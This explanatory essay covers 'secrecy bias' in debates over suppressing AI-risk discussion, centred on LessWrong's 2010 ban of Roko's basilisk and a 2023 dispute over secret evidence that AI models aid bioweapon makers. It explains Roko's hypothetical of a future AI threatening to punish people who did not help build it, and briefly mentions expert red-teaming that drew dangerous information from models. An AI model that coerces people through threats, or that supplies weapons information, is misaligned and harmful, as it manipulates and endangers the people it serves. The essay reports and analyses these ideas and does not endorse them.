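# The "secrecy bias" as a premise in debates about suppressing discussion of AI risk

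## What does "secrecy bias" mean?

"Secrecy bias" is an informal name for the claim that keeping a subject secret or censoring it systematically distorts what people believe about it. The phrase has no agreed definition and can refer to at least three claims: that people overrate whatever others hide from them, that the public record is lopsided because some arguments are missing, and that people who hold sensitive information conceal more than the danger warrants. All three appear in a long-running debate about whether some ideas about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are better left undiscussed.

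The label is rare. In 2013 a blogger, commenting on a newspaper article about people's readiness to trust government secrets, predicted that "some sort of secrecy bias" would one day be added to the list of cognitive biases. A reader who ran an Israeli fact-checking site replied that the same tendency was the basis of conspiracy theories. Neither mentioned AI. The idea is common on forums where people argue about AI risk, but it usually isn't named. In December 2010, in a thread of more than 850 comments on one such forum, LessWrong, one participant suggested that trying to hide something is almost always counterproductive. Another wrote that deleting a post, even just out of regret, creates more confusion than it removes.

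### LessWrong, MIRI and information hazards

LessWrong is a community blog about human reasoning and its failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, founded it in 2009. He had earlier helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It was a small charity that depended on donations, with a budget of about $500,000 in 2008. Its central concern was that a self-improving machine far more capable than people might pursue its goals without regard for them, which in the worst case would lead to human extinction.

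Someone who takes that possibility seriously has a reason to think about secrecy that most bloggers lack, because an idea that helps people understand such a machine may also help them build one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk of harm from spreading true information. The term excludes misinformation, where an obvious remedy is to correct the error. Information that carries some hazard can still be well worth sharing, as in a chemistry lesson.

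A forum digest, *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, classifies information hazards by who receives the information and what they receive. A malicious person may already have the idea for a harmful biological agent and lack only the details of making it, while a careless person may do damage with an idea that had never occurred to them before. Some information becomes dangerous only when technology advances, and some does harm by drawing attention to a subject. The digest also lists "risks of secrecy" and "idea inoculation", in which presenting an idea causes people to dismiss the risk it describes. By this account, speaking about a risk can distort judgement, so silence is not the only source of distortion.

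In AI, the same document can contain both the hazard and the remedy. Participants in the December 2010 thread argued over whether a project close to building a general AI should publish its source code. Supporters thought publication would spread power more evenly and let outsiders correct an unethical project by starting their own version. An opponent answered that anyone who can inspect the code for errors can also run it, so the hastiest group would decide whether to launch. He preferred to let trusted people inspect the code without taking it away, but conceded that even this would attract spies.

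### Three claims under one name

The claim is that an audience overrates something because it is secret, as when a diner thinks better of a sauce because the menu calls its recipe secret. This would be a cognitive bias in the psychologist's sense, a systematic departure from good judgement. Psychologists have tested a version of it called the "secrecy heuristic", the tendency to judge information as better because it is labelled secret.

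Raising one's estimate of a danger can be a reasonable response to a ban. If a person with a good record of judgement bans an idea as dangerous, the ban is some evidence that it is. How much the estimate should rise depends on how plausible the danger was beforehand and how reliable the person is. One participant in the December 2010 thread worked through an example in which Tim announces that aliens exist. Before the announcement, the listener puts the odds against aliens at a million to one and gives even odds that Tim is reliable. A reliable Tim would make this announcement 99 per cent of the time if aliens existed and 1 per cent of the time if they did not. An unreliable Tim would make it half the time in either case. After the announcement, the odds against aliens should fall to about 342,000 to one, while the odds that Tim is unreliable should rise to about fifty to one. Belief in aliens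 roughly triples but remains tiny, and the main effect is to make Tim look unreliable. A much larger rise could be justified if the claim were less outlandish or the source better established. The audience overrates the danger only if its estimate rises by more than is justified, so nobody can measure the overrating without first settling what the right response would have been.

The attention an idea gets is separate from its credibility. One participant in the thread thought that suppressing an idea on LessWrong had made it much more popular and had also given it credibility. Another disagreed about the credibility, because nearly every outsider he could think of who had read the idea found it ridiculous and thought less of the institute for taking it seriously. The two could still agree that more people had heard of it. The term "Streisand effect" refers to this increase in publicity after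 an attempt at suppression, not to whether the new readers believe the idea.

"Bias" here has its statistical meaning, an error in the sample. If a landlord shows a prospective tenant letters from satisfied former tenants and withholds the complaints, the tenant can read every letter correctly and still get a false picture. The tenant's only mistake is trusting that the letters are representative.

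The LessWrong essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* illustrates the structure with a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. In ten thousand flips it will land tails about a hundred times, so a reporter who passes on only the tails has about a hundred true reports to persuade someone that the coin favours tails. The essay applies the same point to arguments, saying that wrong theories also have some valid arguments in their favour and that what readers end up believing depends on who selects the arguments they see.

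Such a selection can also arise without secrecy. A critic in the December 2010 thread observed that organisations devoted to preventing a catastrophe tend to form among the people who think it most likely, and then have an interest in promoting high estimates. Another participant, who thought much of his criticism silly, agreed that self-selection makes such organisations a biased source on the size of the risk. So a lopsided record on AI risk is weak evidence of suppression, and lifting every restriction would not balance it.

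"Secrecy bias" can mean **over-concealment**, the tendency of people who hold information to keep more of it secret than they should. For example, an office manager might stamp the staff holiday rota "confidential" because stamping a document has never got anyone into trouble. In this sense, the term describes the policy of those who hold information, not the reasoning of their audience. The usual explanation is incentives. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that secrecy shields the process of deciding as well as the decision, so the people who decide have less reason to make choices that outsiders would accept. Fear of blame probably adds to the bias, because others can blame whoever leaks information, while the people harmed by needless secrecy may never learn of it.

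In a guide to information hazards in biology, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish put risks from sharing information and risks from secrecy in separate categories, on the ground that a sound decision has to consider both. That is a reason to weigh both risks, but whether people actually err towards concealment is an empirical question. It is hard to answer because the cases that come to light are unrepresentative. The LessWrong discussion *How anticipatory cover ups go wrong* includes the judgement that evading a high-stakes subject is usually a mistake and erodes trust. It also includes the objection that people hear about the concealments that fail, and not about those that work and do no damage.

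### Why the claims come apart

People can overrate hidden information only if they know something is hidden, whereas a skewed record does the most damage when they don't know. A company that buries an unfavourable drug trial distorts every later review of the drug, but readers who have never heard of the trial can't overrate it. Film critics who agree not to reveal an ending may lead people to expect too much of it, but they don't distort debate on any public question. A moderator who wants to avoid one distortion can therefore easily make the other worse. Announcing a deletion tells readers that something is missing but may make them curious about it, while deleting quietly avoids the curiosity but leaves readers to mistake what remains for the whole discussion.

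Over-concealment is independent of both. The stamped holiday rota is needlessly secret, but nobody covets it and not seeing it changes nobody's view of the world. More importantly for the AI case, a laboratory may be right to withhold the method for making a dangerous virus, even though outsiders will then have to judge the danger on thinner evidence. To conclude that a silence is a mistake because it distorts belief, someone has to compare the distortion with the harm that the silence prevents.

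Several other complaints about secrecy often accompany these claims but are not about bias. One participant in the 2010 thread argued that keeping knowledge secret is increasingly impossible, since science needs many people and digital locks last only until someone takes an interest in breaking them. A later LessWrong commenter warned that a research group that adopts heavy secrecy will mainly slow itself down, while governments with more skill and money learn nearly everything it knows. These are arguments that secrecy fails or has too many drawbacks. They could be right even if everyone's beliefs about AI were accurate, so they need different evidence from claims about bias.

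### Kinds of silence

People in these debates also use "censorship" for quite different acts. In the narrower sense, it means that someone with power over a forum removes or prohibits a subject. How much that matters depends partly on how much power the person has. A participant with American legal training said in 2010 that he or she could not give much weight to a blog owner's deletions, because the internet offers so many other places to speak and a blogger has far less force than a government. Others answered that their alarm had little to do with force. Yudkowsky had banned a thought experiment from LessWrong earlier that year, and they had not expected posts to disappear there.

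Self-censorship is a person's own decision to say nothing, out of fear of harm or disapproval. One LessWrong commenter defended a good deal of it, arguing that a listener learns less from a guarded speaker than he could have but ends up no worse informed than before the conversation, whereas a misleading speaker leaves him worse informed. This holds as long as the listener draws no conclusion from the silence. If he assumes that a friend would have mentioned any serious doubts, and the friend kept such doubts back, he ends up misled.

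The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. In the December 2010 thread, for example, a user deleted one of his own comments after someone connected with the Singularity Institute told him that it gave a bad impression. Other readers concluded that the institute had asked for the deletion, and one of them spent hours pressing the point. The user then confirmed that nobody had asked him to delete it, though he had done so only after hearing the criticism. It mattered a great deal who had decided, because the readers wanted to know whether other comments might be deleted too.

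Confidentiality rests on an understanding between the people who share the information, and the terms of that understanding vary. They may agree only not to raise the subject, or they may agree that Bob can tell Dave as long as Charlie doesn't find out. The strictest version forbids any hint from which an outsider could infer that a secret exists. Military contractors work under formal confidentiality arrangements, with background checks, secure rooms and a rule that even a cleared colleague must have a need to know. The existence of such an arrangement can be public while its contents are not, so outsiders can at least allow for what they are missing, which they can't do under the strictest version.

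A rule against off-topic posts only limits where people can discuss a subject. LessWrong also had such a rule. For about the site's first two months, Yudkowsky asked people not to discuss AI there, so that it could establish itself as a forum about rationality. The rule excluded both alarm and scepticism about AI, but people could express either elsewhere. Spam filters are a more extreme case. A participant in 2010 pointed out that administrators everywhere suppress advertisements for Viagra and nobody calls it censorship, although only the motive differs. But readers can't easily check a moderator's motive. A better sign is whether the moderator applies the rule evenly, because a topic rule that in practice removes only one side's arguments skews the record just as a ban on those arguments would.

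## What happened when LessWrong banned a discussion in 2010?

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko published the post that Yudkowsky banned. It described a threat that a future AI might make against people alive today. Roko's reasoning implied that merely learning of the threat put a reader in danger, so the idea became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford had already used the word in this sense in his 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", for an image that erases the mind of anyone who sees it.

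### Roko's argument

Roko imagined a powerful and highly moral AI, built to pursue what humanity would want on reflection. Such an AI would want people to create it as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed to punishing anyone who had known about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more. The AI would be especially likely to punish people who had thought about this argument, because they were best placed to predict what it would do.

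Roko relied on timeless decision theory, an account of rational choice that Yudkowsky had proposed, to argue that a future punishment could influence a donation now. The theory's appeal is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. The standard theory recommends defecting, because it pays more whatever the other player does. But a player who faces an exact copy of herself knows that both will make the same move, so she is choosing between $10 and $1. Under Yudkowsky's theory, players who know enough about each other's reasoning can cooperate even if they live centuries apart. Roko noticed that threats might work the same way. If Alice knows exactly how Bob will decide, his threat can influence her before he exists.

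According to LessWrong's wiki page on the episode, most commenters rejected the argument because the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat. By the time it exists, people have either donated or not, and punishing them would only waste resources. Yudkowsky's theory might answer this objection, but only if each side has detailed and reliable knowledge of the other, and nobody has such knowledge of a machine that doesn't exist. An AI that hoped to benefit from the threat would also do best to let people believe in the punishment and then not carry it out.

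Roko meant the argument as an objection to building an AI of this kind, not as a request for donations. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), LessWrong contributor Rob Bensinger recounts an exchange that makes this clear. A commenter named Gerard said that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates than money, and Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

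### Why Yudkowsky deleted the post

Yudkowsky replied underneath the post, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He then deleted the post with all its comments and banned the subject. He said the ban was meant to spare people horrible nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone who thought about them in enough detail. The concern about nightmares had some basis, since Roko had written that the idea gave one person at the Singularity Institute terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky didn't expel Roko, who later removed the rest of his own posts and comments from the site.

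In one comment, Yudkowsky wrote that people should obviously ignore all blackmail of this sort, and he doubted that anyone foolish enough to dwell on it knew enough to be at risk. But he also wrote that it takes real cleverness to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and that Roko might have given superintelligences a stronger motive to do extremely evil things. Those remarks made it easy to conclude that he thought the argument sound.

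Years later, on Reddit, Yudkowsky separated two claims that his outburst had conflated. He said he had never for a moment believed that Roko's argument was correct, but he had thought that some other argument of the same type might harm people who read it, since somebody might repair the obvious flaws in Roko's version. He saw no benefit to anyone in reading such arguments, so even a small chance of harm was reason enough to remove them, regardless of how plausible Roko's was. He was also indignant that Roko had posted the idea on the public internet despite thinking it might really get people tortured.

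Yudkowsky had been mocked for several years by the time he gave this account, so he had an interest in remembering his motives this way. But some evidence from 2010 supports him. In the December thread *Best career models for doing research?*, one comment states flatly that Roko's post was wrong and that a correctly programmed friendly AI should not be a threat. People who replied treated the comment as Yudkowsky's.

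Yudkowsky's claim that deletion had no downside is the weaker part of his reasoning. If reading the post could only do harm, deleting it was right as long as this reduced the number of readers without causing much other damage. Yudkowsky says he did not foresee how much attention the affair would attract. A ban that sends thousands of curious people looking for a post can easily lead more people to read it than would have done so otherwise.

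### The comments that disappeared

The December thread began with a would-be researcher in Finland who wondered whether to skip university and support himself with freelance journalism. It grew to several hundred comments, many of them about the ban, and some comments that touched on the content of Roko's post disappeared.

Moderators had removed comments without telling the people who wrote them. One commenter found out only because he wondered why nobody had answered him. He had suspected that he might be saying too much, and had asked in the comment for a chance to edit it if he had crossed a line. He pointed out that he would not know if other comments of his had disappeared. Another participant called it "kinda creepy" that even the people being censored didn't know it.

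It isn't clear that anyone intended to hide the deletions from the people whose comments were deleted. One participant recognised a standard tool against trolls, who still see their own comments and assume that everyone is ignoring them, and he thought it impolite to use it on people writing in good faith. Another doubted that the feature was deliberate. LessWrong ran on software adapted from Reddit's, and a commenter on Bensinger's article later explained that Reddit still shows authors the comments that moderators have removed. The moderators may have pressed "delete" without thinking about what the author would see.

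Other readers could at least tell that something was missing. One found big holes in the thread and couldn't reconstruct what had been there. He didn't object to deletion in principle, but he couldn't judge whether these deletions made sense without knowing the reasons for them. He wanted LessWrong to publish a rule on what it would remove, as other forums did.

### A threat against the censor

On 10 December, a user called waitingforgodel announced in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (2010) that he had retaliated (karma is the points that LessWrong users award one another by voting). He explained that seven weeks earlier he had promised to cause a 0.0001% increase in existential risk every time somebody censored a post or comment on the site. Yudkowsky had now deleted something, and twenty minutes later waitingforgodel had, by his own estimate, kept his promise.

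For each deletion, he planned to send an email, or perhaps make a phone call, promoting a law that he expected American conservatives to like. He thought the law would be disastrous for the chances of the first advanced AI being friendly, but he didn't say what it was. He also planned a website that would display posts as they disappeared from LessWrong.

Waitingforgodel denied that his promise was blackmail, which he saw as a one-off transaction. He compared it instead to a fine for driving without a seat belt, where the government sets the penalty and people decide whether to break the rule and pay. Yudkowsky had done the same by threatening to ban people who repeatedly posted dangerous ideas, and waitingforgodel was now doing it to him. He believed that his promise would reduce existential risk on balance, presumably because it would discourage censorship that he thought did more damage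 than his emails.

Waitingforgodel said he chose the number to cancel out Yudkowsky's motive, because Yudkowsky had claimed that the original censorship reduced existential risk by something like 0.0001%. When someone asked for the source, waitingforgodel checked his saved copies of the deleted discussion and conceded that Yudkowsky had not given a figure and that he had been remembering another commenter's attempt to work one out.

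Taken literally, the figure is enormous. 0.0001% is one in a million, and there were about 6.9 billion people in 2010. If waitingforgodel had raised the absolute probability of human extinction by that amount, the expected number of deaths would be

0.000001 × 6,900,000,000 = 6,900.

A critic in the thread, using a slightly lower population, calculated 6,790 expected deaths. This is an average. In 999,999 cases out of a million the emails cause no deaths, and in the remaining case everybody dies. The figure leaves out people who would otherwise have been born later, so the participants treated it as a minimum. The phrase "a 0.0001% increase" could instead mean that the existing risk grows by a millionth of itself. In that case, if the risk began at 10 per cent, it would rise by one in ten million, and the expected deaths would fall to 690.

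A few emails could not plausibly have had the effect that either version describes. One commenter pointed out that if one person in six thousand did what waitingforgodel had done, humanity should be doomed, because about 1.15 million people would each add a one-in-a-million risk, for a total of more than 100%. He put the real effect of the emails at 10⁻¹⁵ or less, or under a hundred-thousandth of one expected death. Even the critic who arrived at 6,790 sincerely doubted that the claim was true. People were appalled because waitingforgodel appeared to believe it and had gone ahead anyway.

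The post soon stood at minus 75 points. One reader, who was offended by the censorship and had upvoted waitingforgodel's earlier comments, told him he was losing the moral high ground. This reader argued that critics should campaign for a change of policy and find ways round the ban while moderators still allowed people to criticise the censorship. If moderators began deleting the criticism too, everyone should leave. Another participant had already begged waitingforgodel to drop the threat because it let Yudkowsky claim the moral high ground.

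The seat-belt comparison soon drew objections too. A fine affects the driver who breaks the law, whereas the emails endangered the whole world. Legislators answer to voters and a forum's moderators risk losing members, but waitingforgodel answered to nobody. There were also gentler ways to protect readers from a subject that upset them, and one suggestion was to write such comments in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that people would see the text only if they chose to decode it. A supporter of this idea told waitingforgodel that he might have thought of it himself if he had kept thinking instead of "pretending to destroy the world".

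According to waitingforgodel, Yudkowsky thought the only correct response was to ignore the increase in risk. He had recommended the same response to Roko's imaginary AI, on the principle that nobody has a reason to threaten a person who never gives in. Meanwhile, people with sensible objections to the ban had to explain that they did not support waitingforgodel.

### Who was distressed, and who kept quiet

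The replies to waitingforgodel contain some of the best evidence on whether the idea hurt anyone. In one comment, which others in the thread attribute to Yudkowsky, the writer claims that the idea had caused immediate and severe mental torment to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or strong tendencies towards it, and that he knew of at least two reports. Yudkowsky wrote that he had deleted the post strictly to protect readers, but hadn't realised at the time that it could do immediate damage to unusually vulnerable ones. This seems inconsistent with his comment in July, where he listed nightmares first among his reasons. Perhaps he had since learned of worse cases.

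In the fullest first-hand account, the writer says he did not take Roko's post seriously when it first appeared. His "severe mental trauma" began later, when he read that Yudkowsky had censored the post and concluded that others must be taking it very seriously. He still didn't think the idea was sound, and he attributed much of his distress to existing anxiety and depression, with isolation as the main cause. The ban seems to have caused him some of the fear it was supposed to prevent. However, this is one person's recollection, and something else might have upset him without the ban.

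Other readers' reactions varied. Several wished they had never learned of the idea, including one who had been nervous about the fuss, looked the idea up and regretted it. Several others found it silly, and one hadn't bothered to remember the details. Someone who had not read it welcomed the ban because he considered Yudkowsky a better decision theorist than himself. Commenters are not a random sample, so the replies can't show how common each reaction was. Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, reported that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously.

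The accounts from 2010 include Roko's report of one unnamed person's nightmares, at least two cases of severe distress that Yudkowsky had heard about, and a first-hand description of trauma from someone who was already unwell. Wikipedia later carried a more dramatic claim than these accounts support, that reading about the idea had caused "nervous breakdowns".

The participants also disagreed about whether anyone could benefit from discussing the subject. A supporter of discouraging discussion argued that thinking about the idea would almost certainly change nothing, but had a tiny chance of doing tremendous harm and no matching chance of doing tremendous good. Another commenter, who had resisted the urge to look, said that if a human could come up with a dangerous idea then so could an AI, and it might be better to look for a solution before that happened. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether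 he regretted knowing about the basilisk, he replied that this was "not a difficult research problem" and that he needed no help with it. He thought only the two or three people working on the exact code of a self-improving AI would ever have a legitimate reason to think about it. Outsiders could hardly check this without discussing the idea.

In the careers thread, one defender of the ban had an answer to a critic but was reluctant to give it because he feared it would make the idea more dangerous to people who had heard of it without fully understanding it. He added that such reluctance might explain why most people discussing the ban seemed to think it was wrong.

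The effect he described could be large. If a hundred readers are evenly divided, and 40 per cent of the ban's opponents comment but only 10 per cent of its supporters do, the thread will contain twenty opponents and five supporters. A newcomer will think that opinion runs four to one against the ban. Nobody measured the real proportions. Supporters could also defend the ban without describing what it covered, as several did in reply to waitingforgodel. Opponents could be missing from the thread too, since moderators had deleted some comments and one participant had invited anyone who still sided with waitingforgodel to find another site. His remark is still a good reason not to judge opinion by counting comments, and the same difficulty arose when people argued about what the experts thought of the idea.

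### How the idea became famous

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor described the affair on RationalWiki, a website that criticises pseudoscience and other fringe beliefs. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that people on LessWrong accepted Roko's argument. The passage grew into a separate article. Because LessWrong's members couldn't discuss the subject on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main source of information about it for several years.

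In 2014 the basilisk appeared in the popular web comic xkcd, and the online magazine *Slate* published an article about it by David Auerbach, headlined "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that at least some LessWrong members believed everything the argument required. According to LessWrong's wiki page, no outside source making this kind of claim had offered any evidence except the moderation itself. Outsiders had to infer members' beliefs from the ban, which also made it hard for members to correct them.

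The ban lasted about five years. In 2015 Bensinger told readers that it was no longer in effect, although moderators might still delete particularly low-quality discussions. He also tried to correct errors about the episode. Anyone with a few points could publish on LessWrong, so the appearance of Roko's post there did not mean that anyone else agreed with it. RationalWiki had described the basilisk as an argument used to persuade people to adopt certain beliefs about AI or even to donate money, but Bensinger had never seen anyone cite a case of this. He suspected that other publications had copied the mistake from RationalWiki. Roko had argued that a certain kind of AI would punish people who didn't donate, and therefore that nobody should build it. His critics kept the premise but replaced his conclusion with its opposite. Bensinger also objected to articles that presented the underlying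 problems in decision theory as one forum's obsession, since philosophers and computer scientists work on them too.

Bensinger criticized how Yudkowsky had handled the post. If it seemed likely that someone could repair Roko's argument, he wrote, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If it did not seem likely, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real information hazards.

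LessWrong's wiki page concludes that the ban had the opposite of its intended effect, and the order of events supports this. It is harder to say how much of the idea's fame is due to the ban, because nobody knows how many people would have read the post if Yudkowsky had left it alone. A story about a vengeful machine that punishes people who have heard of it is also appealing in itself, and the wiki page compares it to creepypasta, the horror stories that people share online for fun. The most prominent coverage came four years after the deletion, when the story had already been on RationalWiki for years.

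The ban was also unusually conspicuous. Yudkowsky publicly shouted at Roko, then removed a post that many people had already read. He later admitted that he had botched it and should have sent Roko a private message asking him to take the post down. It seems Roko would have agreed.

Quieter censorship can go unnoticed. A commenter on Bensinger's article said that an automatic filter on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about the car maker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Another commenter doubted that active and reasonably intelligent users could be fooled for long. Examples like these can't show how often suppression backfires, so psychologists have tried to measure it by experiment.

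## How is the secrecy bias used as a premise?

Opponents of LessWrong's 2010 ban complained that it had backfired, and some also used the claim that secrecy distorts judgement to argue about what readers should believe and how a forum should behave. This reasoning takes four main forms and also appears in a later dispute about AI and biological weapons. The commenters were writing ordinary forum posts and didn't use the phrase "secrecy bias", so the numbered steps here are reconstructions.

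### Discounting hidden evidence

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the LessWrong user 1a3orn checked the evidence behind a policy paper on open AI models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, partly because they might help people make biological weapons. 1a3orn wanted evidence that a model could provide information people couldn't easily find elsewhere, and that lack of knowledge was what stopped them from making such weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

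The best evidence 1a3orn found came from the AI company Anthropic. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models, and the company concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small in 2023 but growing fast. Anthropic published this conclusion without the data, so readers couldn't tell what "small" meant or whether the experts had spent as long searching the internet. 1a3orn granted that the company's statement was "more than zero evidence" but thought it was a poor basis for policy.

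In general form, the argument is:

1. Readers cannot inspect the evidence for a danger.
2. If they cannot inspect it, they cannot find mistakes in it or see what the people reporting it have left out.
3. Evidence that outsiders have not checked deserves less weight than evidence that has survived their checks.
4. Therefore, readers should believe in the danger less than they would if the same evidence had survived outside checks.

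The same post supports the second step with another case. Researchers had asked people with some biology training to use an open model to work out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. No group attempted the task with a search engine alone, so the experiment could not show that the model made any difference. One of the researchers later agreed that the paper had not shown that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism. 1a3orn could find the flaw because the researchers had published their design, whereas an equally serious flaw in Anthropic's tests might have gone unnoticed.

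The conclusion concerns only how much weight the evidence deserves. Concluding that the danger is probably small would also require knowing which way the hidden evidence points. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the influenza experiment, wrote that people in the field commonly have evidence they think too dangerous to share, such as realistic ways for a non-expert to recreate the 1918 virus. If researchers withhold the most alarming details because those would be the most useful to an attacker, the public record makes the danger look smaller than it is. A company that wants laws that would burden its competitors could make the danger look larger than it is by publishing only its alarming results.

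Readers can correct for the selection only if they know the reporter's rule for choosing what to report, as with the biased coin in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. Secrecy also makes it harder to correct mistakes by the people who hold the evidence. The SecureBio employee acknowledged that someone who has misinterpreted an example and thinks it too dangerous to share "is still wrong".

### What other people's fear is worth

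Readers who can't inspect the evidence can still consider the opinions of people who have seen it. In December 2010, a LessWrong commenter who did not want to read Roko's post tried to work out how dangerous it was from the reactions of four people who had studied the idea. Yudkowsky had censored it, and Roko seemed to wish he had never thought of it. The users Vladimir Nesov and Vaniver had reached opposite conclusions, Nesov that it was dangerous and Vaniver that it was not. The commenter raised the estimate of danger three times, lowered it once and ended up more worried than before, because Vaniver would have had to be a better reasoner than the other three combined to offset their reactions.

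An objector replied that Roko seemed to have regretted his post after talking to Yudkowsky. His regret was still some evidence that Yudkowsky was right, but it wasn't independent confirmation.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts by giving the idea a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that people who study a dangerous idea come to fear it 80 per cent of the time, and people who study a harmless one come to fear it 20 per cent of the time. Each independent report of fear then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each report of no fear multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. After three reports of fear and one of no fear, the odds are

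1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 16/9,

which is a probability of 64 per cent.

Suppose that when Roko talked to Yudkowsky, he had a 50 per cent chance of adopting Yudkowsky's fear, whether or not it was justified, and otherwise made up his own mind. Roko would then be afraid 90 per cent of the time if the idea was dangerous (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60 per cent of the time if it was harmless (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). His fear would multiply the odds that the idea is dangerous by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If he was certain to adopt Yudkowsky's fear, the multiplier would be 1, so the reader would learn nothing from Roko's fear.

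| How the fearful people reached their views | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| All three independently | 64% |
| Roko had a 50% chance of copying Yudkowsky | 40% |
| Roko was certain to copy Yudkowsky | 31% |
| Roko and Nesov were both certain to copy him | 10% |

So even if the objection is right, the commenter could still have good reason to be more worried than before. The estimate would return to its original value only if Nesov, too, had copied Yudkowsky.

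The commenter answered with a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which implies that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions can't keep disagreeing. The commenter assumed that Yudkowsky and Roko had each moved towards the other by about the right amount. Their opinions would then carry the same information after the conversation as before it, just as 10 and 10 have the same average as 5 and 15. This argument works for averaging opinions, but the commenter's original method counted each opinion as a further reason to worry. When two people pool their evidence perfectly, each one's final opinion reflects all of it, so a listener who counts both opinions counts the evidence twice.

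The objector also doubted that the theorem applied, because real people aren't ideal reasoners and one may win the other over just by being more persuasive. The commenter offered to donate $50 to the Singularity Institute if Yudkowsky would say whether he had lowered his estimate. Roko then confirmed that he had discussed the matter with Yudkowsky by private email, and said that they had reasoned it through. His reply didn't show how much of his fear came from Yudkowsky.

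Vaniver suggested that all four people might be right, because an idea might be like a germ that harms only people who are susceptible to it. Three people could fall ill while a fourth stays well. The example above omits this possibility because it treats an idea as either dangerous to everyone or harmless to everyone.

The commenter admitted that all this testimony was weak evidence, but thought it was a mistake to prefer one's own unsupported opinion for that reason. This is a good answer to anyone who discounts testimony too heavily, because a reader who ignores what other people report is left with his earlier beliefs, which may have even less support. Majority opinion would not have helped either. A participant who rated the danger very low expected most people on the site to agree, but didn't think this should persuade anyone, because people who know little about the subject tend to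 hold that view.

### Who has to prove the need?

In a later dispute, a LessWrong user wanted the site to ban posts about *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book notorious for its claims about race and intelligence. The user feared that a public backlash would damage AI safety research, and estimated that the ban would affect fewer than five posts a year. An opponent wrote that censorship, like war, is sometimes necessary, but "you should insist on really good evidence before you commit to it".

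The argument for making openness the default can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Censoring a subject usually distorts what people believe about it, and this does harm.
2. Anyone who proposes something that usually does harm should first show that it is needed.
3. Therefore, anyone who wants silence on a subject must prove the need for it, and until then other people may discuss it.

In the dispute about the book, an advocate of the ban could have met this burden with a survey. The opponent suggested asking people who had left LessWrong, or who rarely took part, which posts had put them off and whether they would return if those posts disappeared. The survey would have carried little risk. Without it, both sides were guessing, and when there is so little evidence, whoever bears the burden of proof loses. The opponent believed that free discussion attracted the kind of people who go on to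 work on AI safety, but admitted to extrapolating from personal experience.

Someone who wants to suppress discussion of an information hazard may be unable to meet the burden of proof in public. For instance, someone who knows an easy way to make a dangerous virus could prove that it works only by revealing it. If people may discuss anything until somebody publicly proves the danger, they will discuss the method whether or not it works. But excusing people from giving proof whenever they say the proof is dangerous would be just as bad, because anyone could then silence any subject. The argument therefore needs a kind of proof that people who know of a real hazard can give without spreading it, and that people who are mistaken usually can't give.

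In 2023, a commenter replying to the SecureBio employee proposed a standard of this kind. An organisation that wants laws passed because of secret information it holds must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence, funding and freedom from bias. Any reasoning it publishes should be easy to follow, avoid claiming too much and give critics ways to prove it wrong. The organisation should also invite people it trusts who disagree with it to work with it on the question, and pay them for their time. The commenter thought this was necessary because basing laws on secret evidence is an extraordinary thing to ask of a democracy.

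Another participant doubted that it was so extraordinary, since laws about spying and nuclear secrets often depend on what intelligence agencies know. A third brought up the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and thought that secret evidence for something will turn up when rulers want it. These precedents support the proposed standard better than they support general trust or general suspicion. The agencies did sometimes know things they couldn't publish, but the public had no good way to tell when.

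The participant who had mentioned nuclear secrets also pointed out that an organisation may have to hide very little. One proposal was to make developers legally liable if people misused the models they released. The case for it depended on three claims. The first was that AI models would soon offer dangerous information that people couldn't easily get elsewhere, and the evidence for that might be hazardous. But anyone could publicly debate the other two, which were that users can easily remove the safeguards from an open model and that liability would encourage developers to find better ones.

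Someone could also argue that the burden of proof belongs on the other side, because people who want to do something irreversible should first show that it is safe. As one commenter observed, a developer who has released an open model can't take it back. Choosing between the two defaults requires comparing the consequences of each when it leads to the wrong decision, and the claim that secrecy distorts judgement covers only part of one side of that comparison.

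### Debunking a forbidden idea

After the ban, a LessWrong commenter argued that hiding Roko's basilisk could make people more likely to believe in it. A reader who respected Yudkowsky would be more frightened if he treated the idea as dangerous than if he called it nonsense. Someone who wanted to use this observation against the idea itself could reason like this:

1. People take the idea seriously because someone banned it.
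2. They would have taken it seriously for this reason whether or not it was sound.
3. Therefore, the fact that they take it seriously is no evidence that it is sound.
4. Therefore, the idea is unsound.

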